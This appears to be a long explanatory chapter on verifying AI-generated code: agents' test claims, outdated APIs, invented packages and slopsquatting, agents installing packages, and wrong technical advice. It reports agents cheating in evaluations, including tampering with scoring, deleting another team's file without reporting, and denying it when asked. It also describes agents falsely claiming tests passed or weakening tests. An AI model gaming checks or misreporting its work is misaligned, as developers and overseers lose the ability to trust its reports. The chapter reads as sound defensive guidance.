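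Human review is slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reported that six months of scanning had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing new.

Anthropic normally sends reports only after human review, but a project can choose to receive findings straight from the model through Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. VulnCheck objects that this shifts validation to maintainers. It does, but the projects ask for it, and Anthropic recommends the service only to those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The curl team can keep up better than most, but eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. He also wrote that curl might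 reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

In the pilot, maintainers had fixed more than half of the reported problems by mid-November. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes among the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public. This large difference doesn't show that human checking alone gets bugs fixed, because the pilot was much smaller, its reports came with a proposed solution, and Anthropic's list may not include every fix.

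### When an agent reports that the tests passed

MDASH's prove stage works because a program has to crash before the system counts a finding as proven. A coding agent on a developer's machine often ends its work with only a statement such as "I ran the tests and they all pass". This is a model claim like any other, and the agent may have run all of the tests, some of them, or none.

Asking the agent whether it did so is a poor check. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

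The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

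According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gaps this wide are a good reason to consider which model an agent runs on before relying on its summary.

But the rates cover many kinds of cheating, in scenarios that probably contain more tempting shortcuts than everyday work, so they don't measure how often an agent falsely reports a test run. An average can also hide frequent cheating in one scenario. A model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also scores 0.8%. Gray Swan also doesn't count honest mistakes as cheating. If an agent accidentally tests an old copy of the code and truthfully reports that the tests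 passed, its score doesn't change, even though the developer still has a broken program.

It is better to check the run itself. Suppose that an agent has repaired the `parse_size` function from the QEMU example and reports that all tests pass. The developer can check this as follows:

1. Find the test command and its output in the agent's log, not in its summary. If the log contains no test run, treat the change as untested.
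2. Read the counts. The line `1 passed, 412 deselected` means that the agent ran one test and left out 412.
3. Check how the command reports failure. In most shells, `pytest | tail -5 && echo OK` normally prints "OK" even if tests fail, because the shell only considers whether `tail` succeeded.
4. Look for changes to the tests themselves. `git diff main -- tests/` shows whether the agent has deleted a comparison or marked a failing test to be skipped.
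5. Commit the change and run all the tests in a clean copy of the project, which `git worktree add --detach ../check` creates. Tests sometimes pass only because of a leftover file in the agent's own folder.

If the tests take only a few seconds, the developer can skip the first three steps and go straight to the clean copy. The fourth step is still necessary, because a test the agent has weakened will pass in the clean copy too.

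## Looking up an API that has changed since the model was trained

Claims about an API are often the easiest model claims to check, because the library is already on the developer's machine. Models still get many of them wrong, including when they run as agents. If a library's developers rename a function or change what it returns after the model's training data ends, the model may keep suggesting the old call.

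The obvious remedy is to give the model the new documentation. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries: NumPy, pandas, SciPy, scikit-learn, Matplotlib, Keras, JAX and PyTorch. The changes appeared in versions released after December 2023, and the 11 models tested were trained on earlier text. Ten were open models from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

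The experiment covered three types of change:

- 45 deprecations, in which developers remove a function or advise against it, and name a replacement. For example, SciPy dropped `scipy.histogram` and refers users to `numpy.histogram`.
- 128 modifications, in which a function's name, parameters or return type changes.
- 97 additions of new functions.

For each change, every model had to write a short program that used the new form of the API. The researchers then ran each program with the library version that introduced the change.

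### Documentation helped more than a larger model

At first the models received only a short description of each change. On average, 25% of their programs did not reflect the change at all, and only 43% of the others ran without an error. When the models also received the official documentation, the share that did not reflect the change fell to 7%, and 66% of the others ran without an error.

The researchers also tried two extra instructions. One was to reason about the change before writing any code. The other was to check the finished program for the old function and for invented arguments, and rewrite it if it contained either. Each row of this table covers 2,970 programs, one for every combination of model and API change.

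| What the model received | Programs that used the new API and ran |
|---|---|
| Description of the change | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning first | 60% |
| The same, with reasoning first and a review afterwards | 67% |

Documentation mattered more than model size. With documentation, the smallest DeepSeek-Coder succeeded on 62% of the changes. The largest, about 25 times its size, succeeded on 42% without documentation and 69% with it. The largest CodeLlama did no better than the smallest when both had documentation.

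Modifications were the hardest type of change, possibly because the function often keeps its name and the model uses the parameters it learned for the old version. Documentation didn't always help. GPT-4o mini wrote 94 working programs for the 128 modified APIs from the descriptions alone, and 87 when it also had the documentation. Deprecations were easier, partly because many of the replacements were older functions that the models already knew.

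Even with documentation and both instructions, 976 programs failed. Of these, 195 didn't use the new API at all. Another model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the failures by type, and its labels matched human labels in 45 of 50 cases. Among the 195 programs, 42% left the change out, 16% used only the old API, and 12% mixed the old and the new. When the API was a new addition, the models most often invented a function instead (63%), but there were only 19 such failures.

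In one case, GPT-4o mini was asked to use `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy added in version 2.0. The model instead called the older function `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. The program runs and prints the right answer for the model's own example, but the two functions treat missing measurements differently. If an array contains several NaN ("not a number") values, `np.unique` normally merges them into one, while `unique_values` keeps them all.

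The other 781 programs at least partly used the new API but crashed. Wrong parameters caused 27% of these crashes, and false assumptions about what the function does or returns caused 16%. Nearly half came from syntax errors and similar mistakes unrelated to the API change.

For example, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's integration function `cubature` with a rule named `genz-malek`. The correct name is `genz-malik`, but fixing the spelling would have led to another error, because this rule requires at least two dimensions and the program's integral had one.

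Ashik and colleagues counted a program as correct if it used the new API and ran, so the share of programs that also did what they were supposed to do may be lower than 67%.

### Newer models know more, but the gap remains

All 11 of those models are old. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compared functions that stayed the same in every version with functions that developers added, removed or changed. The models had no tools and no extended reasoning, so the results show what they had learned in training.

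| Model | Score on unchanged functions | Score on changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |

Each score averages several tasks, such as naming the function that fits a description or listing a function's parameters. In a separate PyTorch run with extended reasoning, three models scored higher overall but still did progressively worse on changed functions in later versions. Companies have since released stronger models, and the gap has narrowed with each generation.

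Telling a model which version of the library the project used did not improve its answers. Adding the documentation's description of the required function raised the scores by 10 to 20 points. A developer will therefore probably get better answers by pasting the relevant entry from the NumPy 1.26 manual than by writing "we use NumPy 1.26" in the question.

When the models chose the wrong function, it was often a common one that exists in almost every version, so the code can run even though it does the wrong thing. It was rarely one that existed only in another version. Confusion between versions was more visible in the parameters. When the models had to list all of a function's parameters, generally 6% to 14% of their answers belonged to a different version.

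### Web services and everyday code

A program uses a web API by sending requests to a server, often one that another company runs. These requests are harder to get right than ordinary function calls because their arguments can go in several places, including the address, headers and body.

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, wrote 395 tasks for the APIs of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. They tested 21 open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini without giving them documentation. The best open model, Code Llama 70B, completed 30% of the tasks, and GPT-4o completed 60%.

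The researchers then gave the models the correct address and type of request, leaving only the arguments to fill in. Code Llama 70B still completed only 40% of the tasks, and GPT-4o completed 77%. Between 6% and 31% of the open models' arguments, depending on the model, were ones the API doesn't allow.

Newer models also have trouble with web services that have changed recently. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, March 2026) reports results for 117 requests for code that uses Google's Gemini API. Google had replaced its old library for this API with a new one. Without help, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the new library in 28% of cases and Gemini 3.0 Pro in 6.8%. Google's migration guide shows that the old Python code begins with `import google.generativeai as genai`. That line still works on a machine with the old library installed, though the library's final release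 prints a warning that support has ended.

Controlled tests don't show which mistakes developers run into at work, so *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined 230 code changes in which developers fixed an AI tool's mistake, 453 exchanges from shared ChatGPT conversations, and interviews with 20 people who program with AI. It found 36 cases of a wrong API, 32 of the right API with wrong parameters, and nearly 70 of functions or attributes that didn't exist.

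These are counts of reported problems, so they don't show how often a model gets an API wrong. The reports also cover many tools and several years, and they don't come from tests of particular models. Missing functions are probably overrepresented, because they cause an error as soon as the code runs, while a wrong function that runs without an error may go unnoticed.

One developer wanted to detect the Caps Lock key with the Python library `keyboard`. ChatGPT suggested `keyboard.is_pressed(20)`, which detected the letter T instead. Windows has two numbering systems for keys, and 20 means Caps Lock in one and T in the other. The function exists and accepts a number, so the mistake only shows up when someone presses the keys.

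In another conversation, ChatGPT called a method that did not exist. When the developer reported the error, the model suggested several other fixes, which led to more missing names. After a few rounds, it returned to a solution with the original problem. The developer could have ended this sooner by looking up which methods the object has.

### Six checks, from the version to the behaviour

Suppose that a shop's program needs a list of unpaid orders from a web service. The programmer uses `requests`, a popular Python library for web requests, and a model suggests this call:

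```python
requests.get("https://shop.example/orders", data={"status": "unpaid"})
```

A developer can check it in this order:

1. Find the installed version. `python -m pip show requests` prints it. The developer should run the command in the same environment as the program, because one computer can hold several copies of a library. In a JavaScript project, `npm ls` followed by the library's name does the same job.
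2. Confirm that the name exists in that version. `python -c "import requests; print(requests.get)"` prints a description of the function if it exists and an error if it doesn't. If the whole library is missing, the developer should not install it before finding out whether it is the right one, since models also invent library names.
3. Compare the signature, which is the list of parameters that the function accepts. `python -c "import inspect, requests; print(inspect.signature(requests.get))"` prints `(url, params=None, **kwargs)`. The last item means that the function takes other named arguments and passes them on, so the signature doesn't rule out `data`.
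4. Read that version's documentation and changelog. `python -c "import requests; help(requests.request)"` prints the documentation that came with the installed copy. A changelog can reveal changes that the signature doesn't. For example, PyTorch 2.6 made `torch.load` refuse some files by default that earlier versions had loaded, although the call looks the same.
5. Run a minimal call outside the program, with one simple input, to see whether it works at all.
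6. Test the behaviour that matters. Here the service should return unpaid orders and leave out paid ones.

The suggested call passes the first three checks because the library and `get` both exist and `get` accepts `data`. The minimal call may also succeed, because the server responds normally with a list of orders.

But `data` puts the pair in the body of the request, and servers commonly ignore the body of this type of request. The list would then include paid orders too. If the test database contains only unpaid orders, the result still looks right.

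The documentation from step 4 points to the mistake. It states that `data` goes in the body and `params` goes in the query string, the part of an address after the question mark. The developer can confirm this without a network connection, because `requests` can build a request without sending it:

```python
import requests

url = "https://shop.example/orders"
pair = {"status": "unpaid"}

a = requests.Request("GET", url, data=pair).prepare()
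b = requests.Request("GET", url, params=pair).prepare()

print(a.url, a.body)
print(b.url, b.body)
```

The output is:

```
https://shop.example/orders status=unpaid
https://shop.example/orders?status=unpaid None
```

Only the second request has `status=unpaid` in its URL. The developer can make this check a permanent test with `assert b.url.endswith("?status=unpaid")`, but the test should inspect the request that the real program builds, not a copy written for the test.

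This still doesn't show that the service supports `status`. The parameter might be called `state` instead, and many services ignore unknown parameters. To find out, the developer can create one paid and one unpaid order in a test account and check that the request returns only the unpaid one. If both orders were unpaid, the test would pass even if the service ignored the filter.

The same mistake is easy to make in JavaScript with Axios, the library that Maninger and colleagues used. In `axios.post(url, {...})`, the second argument becomes the request body. Query parameters go in the third argument, under `params`.

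The first three checks take a few seconds each and can make the slower ones unnecessary. If the function doesn't exist in the installed version, the developer doesn't need to test its behaviour. But when time is short, it is better to skip the early checks than the last one, because a good test of the behaviour will usually also fail if the name or signature is wrong.

### What automatic tools catch

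A type checker such as Mypy or Pyright automates much of steps 2 and 3 without running the program. It can report a misspelled function name or text passed where a function takes a number, often while the developer is still typing.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues, whose comparison of Pyright with a language model came up earlier, measured how much such tools can catch. Their six models, most of them old and three small, used nonexistent library features in 8% to 40% of their answers. The tools flagged 14% to 85% of these, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

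The researchers also inspected 600 of the failures by hand and judged that a tool of this kind could have caught 77% of them in one test set, 70.5% in another and 48.5% in the third. The best measured result is higher than this ceiling because the tools sometimes flagged a faulty program for the wrong reason.

Type checkers can miss errors that depend on details the definitions leave out. NumPy's `random.choice` picks items from a one-dimensional list, but a model passed it a list of pairs, `[(3,3),(3,4)]`, which NumPy treats as two-dimensional and rejects when the program runs. The type checkers accepted the call because their definitions didn't specify the number of dimensions.

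*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that checks code against a library's official documentation. The tool was tested on 51 cases in which Android programs had to move from an old API to a new one. Two open models, Qwen2.5 and Codestral, rewrote the code. In one case, the new code set the type of a sound with `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a constant that isn't in Android's documentation.

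The tool raised no false alarms, and it found 73% of the hallucinations in Qwen2.5's code and 90% of those in Codestral's. GPT-5 mini, given the same job, found 67% and 56% respectively, and between a third and a half of its reports were false alarms. The sample is small, but we would expect this result, because looking up a name in a complete list leaves little room for error.

The tool doesn't check for real names that a model has used for the wrong purpose. The two models produced 68 faulty rewrites, and 21 of them contained no invented names, so even a perfect version of the tool would have missed almost a third of the faulty rewrites.

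Neither kind of tool would catch the mistake in the call for unpaid orders, because `data` and `params` are both real parameters and both accept a dictionary. Catching it requires knowing that the developer wanted the pair in the address.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues give another example of this problem. They restricted some small models so that their code could contain only functions and parameters found in the libraries' documentation. One task was to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart with a thin line for each value. Without the restriction, a model used a parameter that the library didn't have. When restricted, it used only real parameters but never made the plot horizontal.

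Fixing the errors a type checker reports can also make code run without making it correct. When the researchers had o3-mini repair GPT-4's data-science programs using Pyright's reports, the share that ran rose from 77% to 82%, but the share that gave correct results rose only from 48% to 49%.

### Can an agent do all of this itself?

Current agents can read documentation, compile a program and run its tests, so it is reasonable to ask why developers should still look anything up.

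For popular, well-documented libraries, there is often little need to look up the API. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations* shows how well agents write code for Nuxt, a framework for building websites. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon completed all the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 84% on the first try and 97% when allowed to try again.

Documentation also largely solved Google's problem with its own library. Schmid and McDonald gave the models a "skill", a package of instructions, sample code and documentation links that an agent can open when needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then used the new library in 96.6% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*.

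But documentation helps only if the agent opens it. Vercel, which makes the web framework Next.js, tested agents on functions too new to be in the models' training text. Its *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares four arrangements.

| Documentation available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A skill that the agent could open | 53% |
| The same skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
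| An index of the documentation, always in the agent's instructions | 100% |

In 56% of the cases in the second row, the agent never opened the skill. The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Vercel told the agent it must use the skill, the agent completed one page correctly but missed a change to the project's configuration. When Vercel told it to explore the project first, then use the skill, the agent got both right.

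These percentages are consistent with a set of only 19 tasks, so the perfect score doesn't mean that mistakes have disappeared. A later run on 21 tasks, in Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, had similar results. With the documentation, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 71% to 100% and GPT-5.4's from 86% to 95%.

Cipollone and colleagues offer a likely reason why agents don't open documentation. An agent looks something up when it detects that it hasn't learned the answer. If it has learned an older function that still runs, nothing triggers a search.

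Next.js now tries to prompt the agent in advance. Recent versions include a copy of the matching documentation, so upgrading the framework also updates the documentation. They also add a note to the project's `AGENTS.md`, which many agents read at the start of a session. According to the Next.js manual, the note begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and instructs the agent to read the relevant guide before writing code.

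Developers can do something similar for other libraries by saving the right version's manual in the project and listing its location in `AGENTS.md` so the agent can find it. Somebody has to keep these files current, because agents also follow outdated ones, as happened with an old specification in *Codified Context* (2026).

A compiler, like a type checker, catches a call to a missing function but not an order status in the wrong part of the request. Catching the misplaced status requires a test, which the benchmarks above supply for every task. In everyday work, the agent may have to write the test itself. If it mistakenly treats `data` as correct, it may write a test that checks for the pair in the body, and that test will pass.

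Agents can also run a test command without noticing that it ran no tests. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes an experiment in which a project's instructions contained an outdated test command. In 64 of 80 runs, the agent at least once used a command that ran no tests, and Claude Code never flagged this as an error. The agent had cut the output short with `tail` or `head`, so the failure looked like a success. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the harm was small here, but some of them first checked their fix with a command that ran no tests.

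A developer can therefore leave the first five checks to an agent when the call is routine, the library is popular and the project's tests cover the call. For the sixth, a person still has to decide what the right result is. In the shop example, the developer could ask the agent to name the installed version and the page of documentation it used, and to write a test with one paid and one unpaid order. Before accepting the code, the developer should change `params` back to `data` and confirm that the test fails.

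## Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes invent whole libraries, as well as functions in real ones. Developers usually install libraries as packages from a package registry, a public index such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Installing a package takes one command with its name. Neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, so if a model invents a package name, anyone can publish code under it. The next developer who follows the model's advice then runs that code.

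### A manual for an imaginary package

In a September 2026 study, Dasu and colleagues tested whether models detect impossible requests. In one request, a developer on a deadline needs to load settings from a file with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded with an install command, a usage example, a set of options and a tip never to commit the settings file to version control. The tip is good advice, which makes the invented parts more believable. Of the 17 models in the study, 16 answered as if the package existed.

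Another request included `@secure-io/sanitize`, an imaginary package for cleaning HTML that users submit. MiniMax-M3, which hallucinated least in the study, described it as a lightweight library from Microsoft. A developer who trusts Microsoft has less reason to look the package up, even though the program would rely on it to help block attacks.

The researchers wrote 270 such requests by hand, each with a note on why nobody can fulfil it as written. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package, compiler option or protocol that doesn't exist, or misspelled a real name. They also included 91 requests that were only slightly different but possible, to catch models that refuse everything.

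The models were all open, had 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, and answered each request once. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers with access to the notes, and agreed with human labels in 94% of 138 cases. If a model warned that a package might not exist but wrote the code anyway, the answer counted as a hallucination.

Dasu and colleagues classify each hallucination in three ways:

- **What makes it false.** An absolute hallucination can never be true, like a program that decides whether any other program will stop. A relative one is false only for now.
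- **Where it would show up.** The code might fail to parse, or refer to something that isn't there, or run normally while the explanation is false.
- **How the model behaved.** In 66% of hallucinations the model gave no warning, and in 19% it voiced a doubt and carried on. In most of the others it quietly solved a different problem.

When a language model invents a package, anyone can make it exist by publishing something under that name. The install command then succeeds, so the developer doesn't see the error message that would have exposed the mistake.

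Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests, with rates ranging from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. They wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 possible requests. Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities, but only somewhat better at recognising false names.

| Nonexistent item in the request | Hallucinations, all 17 models | Hallucinations, five largest |
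|---|---|---|
| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| Python package or module | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

Misspelled names of real packages caused trouble in only 14% of cases. A typo looks wrong, while `dotenv-vault-lite` looks like hundreds of real packages.

### Accepting a false name and volunteering one

In these tests the false name came from the developer, so the figures don't show how often a model produces one unprompted. A developer might get such a name from an old tutorial, a colleague or another model's answer.

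The wording of a request affects how often models invent packages. Dasu and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 64% when the request was for internal documentation and 43% when it came from somebody learning the language. Asking the model only whether a package exists is probably better still. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four older models, and three of them recognised more than 75% of the packages they had invented.

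In their main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name nonexistent packages when the prompt doesn't mention any. They gave 16 models programming tasks and collected 576,000 code samples. They took package names from the install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were in neither registry. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

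Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026. The share of package names that didn't exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed in this small group. Companies have since released stronger models, and the models in this test didn't look anything up, which agents can do.

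Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieving relevant information for the models before they answered reduced this to 11.5%.

Some package names that look invented are correct in the code. Python programs load the image library scikit-image with `import skimage`, so the name in the code differs from the name to install. Churilov counted such cases as hallucinations in earlier versions, and correcting this and other errors lowered the rates by about a fifth. But a developer who reads `import skimage` and types `pip install skimage` gets a different package, because somebody has registered that name too.

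### Why it matters that models repeat themselves

Registering an invented package name does little for an attacker unless a model suggests that name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had led to an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the requests and not at all for 39%. An attacker can find the recurring names by asking models the same questions that other users ask.

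In 2024, most invented names each came from only one model. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) likewise suggests that newer models make one-off mistakes and rarely invent the same name. Churilov used far more requests and found 104 names that all five models had invented. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct false names, but accounted for 42% of the times a model used a false name. So most invented names are rare, but a few recur often across models.

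People had registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months. Churilov had accidentally made the list of shared names public. Those names were no more likely to be registered than the others, though the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained an invented name, and someone later registered about 1% of those names. If the registered names came up as often as the others, roughly two to four answers in 10,000 would lead to a newly registered package, and many such packages are probably harmless. The risk from one question is small, but developers ask a great many, and installing one malicious package can give a stranger access to passwords and servers.

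The estimate leaves out names that somebody had already registered when the model suggested them, because these studies count any existing package as real. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives an idea of how many there are. Its detector flagged 179 package suggestions from models that run on a developer's own computer. Half of the names weren't on PyPI, and the rest were there but were flagged for their descriptions and other details. The detector can also flag genuine projects.

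### Demonstrations, a disputed case and real malware

Researchers call registering a package name because models tend to invent it "slopsquatting". The best-documented cases are harmless demonstrations. In one, Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`, although the real tool has a different install command. In early 2024 he published a package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison's note on *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the false command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

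Durnas also describes an invented name that spread without anybody planning it. A model wrote 47 sets of instructions for coding agents, in which it merged the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, into `react-codeshift`. People copied the instructions, and the name reached 237 repositories. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name before an attacker could. The package still got a few downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the instructions.

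PhantomRaven, a set of npm packages that Koi Security reported in October 2025, is harder to classify. Koi counted 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads and said they stole developers' credentials. In March 2026, *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) reported 88 more. The packages' author then told Misal and Raj that the packages were research, meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj found that the code collected email addresses and details of the victims' systems, but apparently no passwords or keys. They still objected that nothing in the packages disclosed an experiment.

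Koi Security believes that PhantomRaven's package names came from model hallucinations. One was `unused-imports`, a shortened form of the real package name, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. But people also shorten names like this without a model, and Durnas admits that the names can't prove what their owner intended.

Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes an August 2026 attack on npm in which the attackers created many accounts and published a few packages from each. The packages installed malware that steals data and lets the attackers control the computer. Paul McCarty, who reported the campaign, thought that the names were either slopsquatted or randomly generated, according to The Hacker News (2026), so the attack's connection to hallucinations is only a guess.

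Churilov offers the most direct link between invented names and malware. Someone published malware under one of the 2,282 names after the models had invented it, and npm removed the package. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware. Neither finding shows that attackers chose the names because models suggested them, or that anyone installed the packages on a model's advice.

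### Checking a package before installing it

Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, retells a near miss at the software company Softjourn. An AI agent recommended a package, and an engineer opened its source repository before installing it, as the company requires. The repository was a few days old and the package had almost no downloads, so the engineer didn't install it. The account is second-hand, but looking at the repository before installing a package is a good check.

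Looking up a package name in the registry is not enough, because the name may belong to a different package from the one the developer needs. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of packages invented by models, and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The `tabula` on PyPI formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012, and the package for PDF files is `tabula-py`.

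A fuller check takes a few minutes:

1. Look the name up without installing anything. `npm view dotenv-vault-lite` returns an error if the package doesn't exist, and `python -m pip index versions tabula` lists the available versions if it does. If the name is missing, the developer should stop and not try similar names.
2. Find the project's official page independently of the model's answer, and copy the install command from there. The documentation for `tabula-py` gives the right name.
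3. Check who published the package and which source repository it links to. `npm view express maintainers repository.url` prints both for the web framework Express. Then open the repository and see whether its own instructions name the package.
4. Look at the age and release history with `npm view express time`. A package that claims to be a well-known tool but first appeared last week is suspicious, and so is one that nobody has updated for a decade.
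5. Read the list of dependencies, the other packages that npm will install along with this one. `npm view express dependencies` prints it. PhantomRaven's packages contained only a "Hello, world!" program, but their lists included a web address from which npm downloaded the harmful part.

The second step is the most useful because an attacker can't easily fake it. Anybody can write a convincing package description and link it to a famous project's repository, but only the project's team can change its official instructions. The page has to belong to the project, because Alibaba's instructions contained the false command for somebody else's tool.

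Download counts are weak evidence that a package is legitimate, because other developers may have followed the same bad advice. Lanyado's empty package had 30,000 downloads, and Durnas found that `unused-imports` still had 233 weekly downloads after researchers had exposed it.

A package that passes all five steps can still become dangerous later. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* describes how attackers took over the account behind keyv in August 2026 and added malware to the package. The library is real, with more than 600 million downloads a month, and its name, publisher, age and official page were all correct.

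A lockfile helps here by recording the exact version of every package in a project, along with a checksum of its contents. `npm ci` installs only what the file lists, so a project that had locked an older version of keyv would not have received the infected version until somebody updated the file. A lockfile does not help with the first installation, though, because it records a malicious package in the same way as any other.

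Teams can also keep an allowlist of checked packages. Spracklen and colleagues call this a blunt method because someone has to keep the list updated. It still works better than checking whether a name is in the registry, because an attacker can add a package to the registry but not to the team's list.

### What happens when an agent installs packages itself

An agent with permission to install packages can skip all of these checks. For example, an agent that needs to read tables from a PDF file might run `pip install` with an invented name. If nobody has registered the name, the command fails and the agent tries other names until one works, so the developer may never learn of the mistake. If an attacker has registered it, the command installs the attacker's package, and the agent continues because there is no error to stop it.

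The malicious code may run during installation or as soon as the program loads the package. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the August packages ran their code on loading because npm had stopped running most installation scripts automatically. An agent that tests its work loads the package within seconds.

*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers used an attack of this kind to run their own code through popular AI assistants. Their paper, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), covers both copying code repositories and installing skills, which are add-on instructions for agents. When installing a skill in the experiments, the agent either used a name it had produced itself or searched and took the top result. It never showed the user a list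 to choose from, though in principle it could have.

Reviewing the agent's work afterwards comes too late to protect the machine it ran on. The reviewer can also easily miss the package, since it may be one new line in a 400-line change that passes its tests (tianpan.co, *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists*, 2026).

Many agents can ask for permission before they run a command. But a hurried developer who is shown only `npm install unused-imports` may well approve it because the name looks right. The developer can instruct the agent to include the package's official page, publisher and first release date in its request. The model can get these details wrong too, so the developer still has to open the page to check them.

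For agents that work unattended, a team can set up a private registry that contains only packages a person has checked and approved, and block access to the public registries. Installing an invented package then fails even if an attacker has registered the name. The agent can still run `npm ci`, because that command installs only the versions in the lockfile. If the agent can edit the lockfile, the team has to block the public registries, because otherwise the agent can add an unapproved package to the file and install it.

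## Technical advice that was acted on: Amazon and Meta, March 2026

If someone asks a language model how a system works and acts on a wrong answer, the result can take down a website even though the model wrote no code and ran no commands. News reports in March 2026 described two such incidents, one at Amazon and one at Meta. Amazon disputes much of the coverage, but both companies confirm that an employee followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool.

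### How often technical answers were wrong

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within about a week, Stack Overflow had banned answers written with it (Willison, 2022). The moderators, quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, said that the answers were often wrong but looked right, and that people were posting thousands of them without the knowledge or the willingness to check them. Spotting a wrong answer often took a detailed read by somebody who knew the subject, and the site's volunteers couldn't keep up.

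In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They compared each reply with the answer that the original asker had accepted, with documentation and with other sources. The labelling took about 216 hours of work. They found incorrect information in 52% of the replies.

| Questions | Replies with an error |
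|---|---|
| Among the most viewed | 45% |
| Average number of views | 54% |
| Among the least viewed | 58% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 47% |
| Posted after it | 58% |

A reply counted as wrong if it contained even one false statement, so some of the 52% may still have solved the asker's problem. The most common fault was misunderstanding the question, which occurred in 54% of the wrong replies. For example, one developer's web page didn't show its file upload field. ChatGPT wrote about file paths and server permissions, while the human answer was to add the right identifier to the field.

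Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 people, 11 of them students, to judge answers to eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run code, but not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognise a wrong answer 39% of the time. Most blamed the convincing explanations, and half blamed their own lack of expertise, but the study found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors.

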